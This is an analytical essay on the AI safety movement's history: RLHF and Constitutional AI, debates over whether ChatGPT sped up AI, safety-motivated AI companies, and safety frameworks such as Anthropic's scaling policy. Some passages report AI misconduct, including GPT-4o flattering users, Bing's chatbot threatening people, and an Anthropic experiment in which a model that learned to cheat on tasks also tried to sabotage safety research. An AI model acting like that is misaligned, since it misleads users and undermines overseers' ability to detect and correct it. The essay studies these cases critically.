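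The safety gains were uneven. On tasks that required answers based only on text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased, and was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and the model usually followed instructions even when they were harmful.

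OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods and a new set of conversations, in which its trainers played both the user and the assistant. It also tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests. By then its researchers had moved far from Christiano's original aim of preparing for the more ambitious methods he thought stronger systems would need.

### Constitutional AI, and what remains in 2026

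In December 2022 Anthropic published a variant called Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgements with those of a model guided by written principles. The model first answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. Engineers train it to imitate the rewritten answers. It then writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Those choices replace human comparisons about harm in training the reward model, although in the original version people still compared answers for helpfulness.

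Using a model to judge responses against written principles makes feedback much cheaper and lets outsiders read the principles. It also spares contractors from reading large amounts of disturbing text. But someone still has to choose the principles, and if the judging model misapplies one, the model in training learns the same error.

Both methods are still in use, though companies have added a great deal to them. Much training now uses tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests, so no person or model has to judge which answer is better. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it trained its R1 model with automatic checks for mathematics and code, followed by a stage that also used reward models of human preferences to make R1 helpful and harmless. Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution. The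 version it published in January 2026 is a long document that explains its reasoning, and Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers. Nine years after the backflip experiment, companies still train models against rewards learned from judgements, but they reveal too little about their training for outsiders to say how much of a 2026 model's behaviour comes from human comparisons.

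### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

In his 2023 essay, Christiano defended the work on three grounds. Researchers need basic solutions before they can study harder problems, because otherwise they can only guess what will go wrong. More ambitious safety proposals use the same parts, especially a reward learned from costly human judgement. Turning theory into working systems also teaches skills that any later safety method will need.

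Christiano also argued that RLHF had done little to hasten dangerous AI. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he wrote, and companies had other ways to fix obvious faults. As RLHF's commercial value grew, it would also become more certain that someone else would develop it. He compared avoiding the work in order to slow AI down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public would keep hating taxes. If safety researchers had kept models clumsy, he argued, people would have underestimated them for longer, and progress might have come more abruptly later.

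Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT had given the public an easy way to see what language models could do. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues.

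Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because so many other things influence investment. It seemed less strange after Habryka explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total spending on AI in 2023, including projects inside Google and Microsoft. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of $10 billion, which is 2% to 5% of that total. He also corrected an error in his objection, which had assumed that the effects of different causes must add up to the total variation. For independent causes, the squares of the effects add up instead. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

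Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of human-level AI. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated the acceleration at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into building general AI, making each dollar three to five times as important as other AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest came from Habryka's belief that ChatGPT might have made the race much worse, and that slightly higher investment would attract still more.

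These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Estimating RLHF's share requires assumptions about how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF and how much would have happened anyway. If RLHF accounts for half of 12 weeks, the middle of Habryka's range, it brought powerful AI forward by six weeks. If another team would have caused three-quarters of that acceleration anyway, the movement's own contribution falls to a week and a half. If RLHF instead accounts for a tenth of two and a half weeks, the middle of Christiano's range, the result is less than two days, even before allowing for other teams. Christiano never gave a figure of a tenth, but he did later guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

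Both men made clear that all these figures are guesses. The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* show that Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half in February 2023, after analysts reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. He also worried that governments might find it much harder to regulate AI with more companies in the race, two of them as large as Google and Microsoft, an effect that is hard to measure in weeks. Another commenter answered that big companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden progress might frighten the public into supporting regulation.

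### Would someone else have done it soon?

There are good reasons to think so. Other researchers had been training machines on human preferences for years, and Ouyang and colleagues list several groups that had applied human feedback to translation, dialogue and story-writing before InstructGPT. The method was cheap, and users liked the results. Christiano added that without his own work, John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good.

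Habryka was not persuaded. GPT-3 had been available for well over a year before ChatGPT, and he knew of no other company focused on making AI more capable that had set up RLHF. Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Schulman cared about safety too, so his example was little evidence of what people without such concerns would do. DeepMind, which had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, is a partial counterexample. But one of Sparrow's senior authors was Irving, who had built the OpenAI team that completed its first RLHF project with language models, so Sparrow does not show that a team without such a connection would have done the same.

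A substitute for RLHF could also have been good enough. OpenAI's own models offer a rough comparison. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), text-davinci-002 learned from human-written demonstrations and highly rated samples, while its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was modest, and other changes between the two models may have contributed to it. In the better-controlled InstructGPT experiment, contractors preferred the RLHF model to the version that had only imitated demonstrations 73% of the time. That is a larger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests, although it measures how often people preferred the answers, not how much better they were.

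A company launching a chatbot worries most about its worst answers, so average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. One reply was that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since older models without RLHF lacked some of Sydney's faults. Without Microsoft's training records, the case is only weak evidence for Habryka's view.

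It seems likely that companies would have adopted RLHF or a close substitute within a few years even without the movement, and that the movement brought it forward. Companies copied ChatGPT quickly, but that doesn't show how long they would have taken on their own, because copying a proven method is much easier than deciding to try it. Christiano disagreed with a commenter who argued that work someone else would have done anyway must be neutral, answering, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." If the movement did bring RLHF forward, it is responsible for both the benefits and the harms of having it early.

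Christiano said the early start was less valuable than he had hoped. It should have given researchers more time to develop successors such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. He had expected these methods to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. He thought the best argument against the value of his work was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked at a smaller scale.

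Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argued in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse within a day of its release in 2016. By making AI systems behave well, safety researchers make them more attractive to customers, investors and governments. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen expected this to happen again with each new generation of AI. He believes the greatest danger is the destructive power that very capable AI would give people, whether or not anyone loses control of it. He therefore fears that much of the alignment work at the leading companies has raised the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster, though he hopes he is wrong.

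Nielsen also calls this work "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it to sell their products. That weakens the charge against any individual researcher, because companies that want the work done will hire someone else if one person refuses, with very little delay. His argument applies better to Christiano in 2017, when few people in the industry thought the method practical, than to someone joining a large company's alignment team in 2026.

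### What success with chatbots says about stronger systems

With RLHF, a small group of people could change the behaviour of a very large model at little cost. Some of the change spread beyond the examples those people had judged. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about computer code, although both were rare in its training. This is encouraging, because nobody can check everything a powerful system does. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not facing the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

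The main problem with RLHF is that it rewards whatever the judge likes. If a judge cannot tell a sound argument from a clever but false one, training will reward both. ChatGPT showed mild signs of this from the beginning. OpenAI explained that it learned to be wordy because its trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough.

A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with users, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. Like the Pong player, the model had done well on the measure it was trained on without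 doing what that measure was meant to encourage.

In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported a more worrying result. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as trying to sabotage safety research. After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools. Other remedies worked, including telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The researchers had set out to produce a badly behaved model, so the experiment does not show how common the problem is in products.

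Anthropic's experiment gives some support to both sides of an old dispute about RLHF. Critics objected that it hides problems without fixing them, and Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF and study the faults directly. Anthropic's researchers found the fault, but a company that had tested the model only in conversation would have thought it was fixed.

RLHF is also easy to undo for anyone with a copy of the model. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to cause a pandemic. A company can use RLHF to shape a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot preserve the effect once other people can retrain the model.

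In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values for now, because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing. Claude learns that priority through the same imperfect training, so Anthropic also needs ways to detect and correct a model that has failed to learn it.

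## AI companies founded over safety concerns

Fear of what advanced AI might do, or of who might build it first, played a part in the early funding of DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI and the split from OpenAI that produced Anthropic. Anthropic's founders included some of the people who had developed RLHF at OpenAI, and it became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Some critics inside the safety movement think that helping these companies get started was the movement's largest effect, and a harmful one.

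### DeepMind, OpenAI and the fear of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, made the first significant investment, about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet him. Thiel had rarely invested outside Silicon Valley, so Yudkowsky's introduction of the founders to him probably mattered more than the modest sum suggests. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky's ideas also directly influenced one of the founders. Jaan Tallinn played a smaller part than some critics imply. In a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1%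 of the company.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". These emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, show that both men feared the technology and treated that fear as a reason to compete.

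OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its patents and encourage its researchers to publish. Its backers, including Musk, Altman and Thiel, had committed $1 billion. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had attended the founding dinner, according to Campos and Schiff. Altman had also privately proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The public commitment to openness was weaker than it looked. Within a month Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

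OpenAI's billion-dollar funding figure was partly for show, as Musk had pushed for a large number so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. As a nonprofit, it raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

### What Open Philanthropy bought for $30 million

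OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support of $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a company at the leading edge would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky.

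Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a leading safety funder. The grant's defenders may be right that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, but they also have to consider how the endorsement affected OpenAI's standing with engineers who worried about safety.

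They may not be right about the money. If the nonprofit's total of roughly $135 million included the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of it. Without the grant, OpenAI would most plausibly have run short of money sooner and turned to investors before 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm. That might have slowed its research a little or exposed it to commercial pressure earlier.

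Open Philanthropy said it would judge its partnership with OpenAI partly by whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. According to one secondhand account, it did, but confidentiality agreements prevent the people involved from describing the changes.

### The safety team that scaled language models

Amodei's safety team at OpenAI did some of the work that made language models powerful. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, he said that the whole reason for scaling the models up was that small ones were not smart enough to train with RLHF. Another founder added that the team had studied scaling because forecasts of AI progress would help persuade people to take safety seriously. The forecasts were also useful to anyone who wanted to build a bigger model. Four of Anthropic's future founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which competitors could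 read.

The founders were describing their own motives years later, but they had little reason to invent a story that supports their critics. Amodei's team sped up the work on larger models, which other powerful people at OpenAI also wanted. In Karen Hao's account, Alec Radford had built the first GPT, Sutskever wanted to test his theories about scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

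By 2020 the group that would leave OpenAI thought it was running out of time to influence how companies built AI, because the scaling laws meant that training a competitive model would cost more each year they waited. Hao reports that several of them, including Amodei, had complained to board members that Altman decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting dissenters believe they had a say. She also reports that Amodei wanted more control for himself.

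In the recorded conversation, one founder told the others that he had been reluctant to go along. He did not know whether more AI companies would be good for the world, and he argued for a long time that they should start a nonprofit and do only safety research. The need for capital eventually persuaded him. *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute interview, describes the new company's purpose more modestly, as a "focused research bet" by a small group with a shared view of AI safety. In its May 2021 announcement, which Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, the company promised "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and reported $124 million in funding, nearly as much as OpenAI had ever raised from donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early. Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX later invested about $500 million, and Amazon invested $8 billion.

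### Did they start the race or improve it?

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's chief executive. Both groups feared a race to build AI, but they joined it and brought in new money and skilled staff. Critics conclude that the safety movement created the competition that companies now cite as their reason for not slowing down.

Richer companies moved slowly, which is the best evidence against defenders' claim that somebody was going to build these systems anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but according to Hao, Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request. So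 for more than two years, rivals could see that scaling worked but did not fully commit to it, and they might have waited longer without OpenAI's example.

The movement more plausibly sped up the scaling of language models by a few years than caused it, because researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies were already asking for larger models and chips kept improving. The movement also isn't responsible for everything OpenAI did. Musk and Altman might have founded OpenAI without any of the movement's donors, and its other leaders might have scaled GPT without Amodei, though probably later.

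Anthropic was founded after OpenAI had set the precedent, so it did more to intensify the AI race than to start it. Its early conduct offers evidence of both restraint and racing. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up a valuable chance to launch before ChatGPT that November. An ordinary start-up would have been unlikely to do the same. Yet in April 2023 a leaked pitch to investors described a plan to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available.

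Anthropic's founders call their strategy a "race to the top". They argue that if a company succeeds commercially while taking safety seriously, competitors will copy its methods, as carmakers copied seat belts. A group that refuses to build the technology can warn people about it, but it cannot show how to build it safely and has no advanced models of its own to study. The founders admitted that their strategy could go wrong.

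Rivals copied some of Anthropic's ideas, including its responsible scaling policy. But they are most likely to copy safety measures that cost little or help sales, and they can just as easily copy whatever makes Anthropic's models more capable. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that competition pushes every leading company, including Anthropic, to underinvest in safety.

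In the autumn of 2026, Altman and Amodei also warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. Politicians may listen more readily to such warnings from the people building the technology than from a charity. But outside scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been giving similar warnings since 2023 without running a competing company.

### When safeguards met money

The founders of these companies expected commercial pressure and designed legal structures to resist it. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit arm and could dismiss its chief executive, as it did with Sam Altman in November 2023. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who later testified to concerns about his truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Those concerns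 matter for safety even if no particular model was in dispute, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing.

Altman returned as chief executive within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, as the safeguard's designers intended, but it could not keep the company running without its staff.

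Investors then put pressure on the nonprofit's control. OpenAI has said it had to change its structure to attract the capital its mission required. In late 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control over the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed that October turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. By enforcing charity law, the attorneys general preserved nonprofit control that the board alone might have lost.

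How much they preserved is open to doubt. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to hold to its mission, so on most questions they would be overruling themselves. Musk sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman, and sought more than $100 billion for the nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, the judge had also been reluctant to undo the work of the attorneys general. Musk was an unlikely defender of the nonprofit, since he had suggested an ordinary corporation in 2015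 and owned a competitor by the time he sued.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares and can choose a majority of the board. The trust's early appointees included Jay Kreps, who had built a software company, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix. Anthropic praised both for their experience in growing businesses, but critics would have preferred safety specialists. The trust has never faced a public confrontation like the one at OpenAI, so it is unclear whether trustees could overrule a popular chief executive when thousands of employees hold valuable shares.

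### Bengio asks safety staff to leave

Bengio advised OpenAI when it launched in 2015. On 8 October 2026 he addressed researchers at the leading companies in *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He thought none of the competitors was ready to safely build the AI they were racing towards, so he rejected the claim that an American company must build it before China or another American company does. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, had described the same belief among his former colleagues, that "no one else will act responsibly" (Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, 2026).

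Bengio wrote partly from experience. He said he had played down the risks for years because he wanted to go on doing work he loved, and he suspected that others were doing the same. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

Whether his advice would reduce risk depends on what the people who leave were doing. A researcher who mainly makes a model more pleasant to use is easy to replace, but someone who can delay a release or report a dangerous test result to the board may be much harder to replace. A company that loses everyone in such a position could become more reckless. A mass departure might also deprive the companies of scarce skills and of their claim to be the responsible ones, which a single resignation cannot do.

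LawZero will face some of the same pressures as the companies Bengio wants people to leave. He stresses that it answers to no shareholders, as OpenAI said of itself in 2015, and he plans to raise billions more. Government money may protect it better than donations protected OpenAI, but governments also have reasons to want powerful AI quickly.

### What evidence would settle the question

Some of the dispute is about history, and documents could narrow it. Google's and Meta's budgets and internal plans from 2018 to 2022 would help show when they would have trained very large models without OpenAI's example. OpenAI's board papers could show whether Karnofsky's seat changed any decision. Records of delayed or cancelled releases at Anthropic would show how often the company chose safety when doing so cost money, and records from competitors would show whether they followed its example. Campos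 and Schiff write that a donor would also need to know about the quality of a company's safety research, its culture and its leaders' real intentions, though intentions may be the hardest to establish from documents.

Even with complete archives, it would be hard to tell whether these companies have raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe overall. Suppose the risk would have been 10% without them, and the earlier race raised it to 11%. Their research and example would then have to bring it back down to 10%, a cut of about 9%, to make up for the harm. If the race raised the risk to 15%, they would have to cut it by a third. How much the race raised the risk depends on how hard it is to control very capable AI, and on how well people would have used the extra years.

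## Company safety frameworks: what was promised, what was done and what was withdrawn

Safety frameworks are published policies in which companies link dangerous capabilities in their models to safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its responsible scaling policy, and by late 2025 twelve companies had one. Of all the changes credited to the AI safety movement, the adoption of these frameworks can be traced most clearly to particular people. It also helps show whether such changes last, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both since reached the point where keeping their promises would delay them and cost them money.

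### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, promises to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is the best-developed example. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets this threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. If a model can do that, Anthropic must run filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. Under the original terms, if these safeguards were not ready, the company had to delay the release or stop training more powerful models until they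 were.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was the stricter set for models past the biological threshold. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because in 2023 it could not specify the right protections for models several generations away.

The company also had to notice the danger in time, since a model can cross a threshold between two rounds of tests. The first policy required Anthropic to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, and to leave a sixfold safety margin. A model with a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold could then grow fourfold before the next test and still fall short by a factor of 1.5. But Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that it could not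 predict the margin confidently with its techniques.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a company should do if it does, so if-then commitments are easy to sign. They also require almost nothing of a company until a model gets close to the threshold. The number of companies with frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the movement changed what companies do, and their actions when a model came close are much better evidence.

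### From METR to twelve companies

When Holden Karnofsky and METR, then called ARC Evals, pitched safety frameworks to companies in 2023, they wanted better safeguards and a model for regulation. By Karnofsky's later account, they also hoped that tests tied to specific dangers would help people agree on how risky the models were. Karnofsky says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal. In its first essay on the subject, METR suggested that a company might even keep building stronger models if reckless competitors did, provided it told its employees, its board and the government that doing so was no longer safe.

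Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023 and credited METR with originating the approach that inspired it. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic attributes both to its own example.

A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the British and South Korean governments held a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu, none of which the movement had founded or funded. The commitments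 were voluntary, and several signatories had still not published a framework by the end of 2025. GovAI notes that California, New York and the EU have nonetheless built on the frameworks in their own rules.

There is little doubt that the idea behind the frameworks came from METR's proposal. Named people and dated documents mark each step from that proposal to the Seoul commitments, and the later documents share its distinctive pairing of thresholds with safeguards. It is harder to say what would have happened without METR. In July 2023, before any framework existed, seven companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and governments would probably have asked for written safety policies eventually. Companies might have responded with general statements of principle, as many had done before. The movement's most likely contribution was to get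 specific conditions into the policies early.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first had to act on its biological threshold in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its staff had concluded that they could no longer make a good case that the risk of the model helping an amateur build a biological weapon was low, though they had not shown that it could do so. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

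Anthropic had described its planned protections the previous October. Access rules would let vetted users, such as safety testers, work under lighter restrictions than the public. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would read each prompt and score the answer while the main model was still writing it. A slower system would check conversations afterwards, using a model that was cheap to run to flag anything suspicious and a stronger one to examine it. When someone found a new jailbreak, staff would retrain the classifiers to catch it.

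Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this standard without its policy. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw compliance with the policy, tracked decisions in other departments that might weaken the classifiers. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

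This is the best available evidence that a framework changed what a company did. Karnofsky helped run the process, and an investigator with access to the company's records could check the mechanism he describes. The filters also inconvenienced paying customers. But Anthropic reports that some competitors have built similar filters. If they did so because of Anthropic's example, its policy had a wider effect, but if they had their own reasons, Anthropic might also have built some filters without a policy.

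The policy had a more mixed effect on security. Employees disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protecting the weights from theft by Anthropic's own skilled technical staff. On 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get hold of an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the company loosened the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. Karnofsky also worries that the effort to protect the weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the company's network, distracted from ordinary security.

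### How much the documents required

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept or name a capability at which they would pause development.

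These percentages measure how closely the documents match an ideal, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company has dealt with 35% of the danger.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues sorted the statements in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework by how strongly each one bound the company, from demanding an action to merely allowing it. Their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, reports that OpenAI asked for tests of only a small minority of known AI risks and left its chief executive free to release very dangerous systems. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

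In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most important training, even though its safety framework was looser than Anthropic's. Anthropic withdrew its firmest promise that same year. Anyone who had read only the frameworks would have expected Anthropic to accept more inconvenience for safety than OpenAI.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which no longer contained that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including ASL-3, but gave up the promise to stop if it could not meet the stricter standards that later models would need.

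| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic stops if it lacks the required safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for later models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Safety goals, once AI can fit two years of progress into one |
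| Plans for stronger models | ASL-4 and above, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models and their safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

Anthropic explained the change by comparing what it had hoped for in 2023 with what had happened. It counted its stronger safeguards and its influence on other companies and lawmakers as successes, and said ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. But it said the thresholds had not created much agreement about the risks, governments had been slow to act, and a company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had concluded in a report that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

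Anthropic had also found it much harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, because a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic could add filters because it was unsure, but it could not expect that uncertainty to persuade its competitors or the government.

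A similar problem arose with AI research, where a positive result could have had far greater consequences for the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as a precaution. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to find that models fell below the highest thresholds, because crossing one would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but its promise gave the people doing the tests a reason to hope that models would fall below the thresholds.

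The old promise was never absolute. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. According to GovAI, this exception widened in October 2024, when Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, although it would then have to press the American government to act. Version 3.0 replaced the high starting standard with a lower one, which Anthropic will exceed if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

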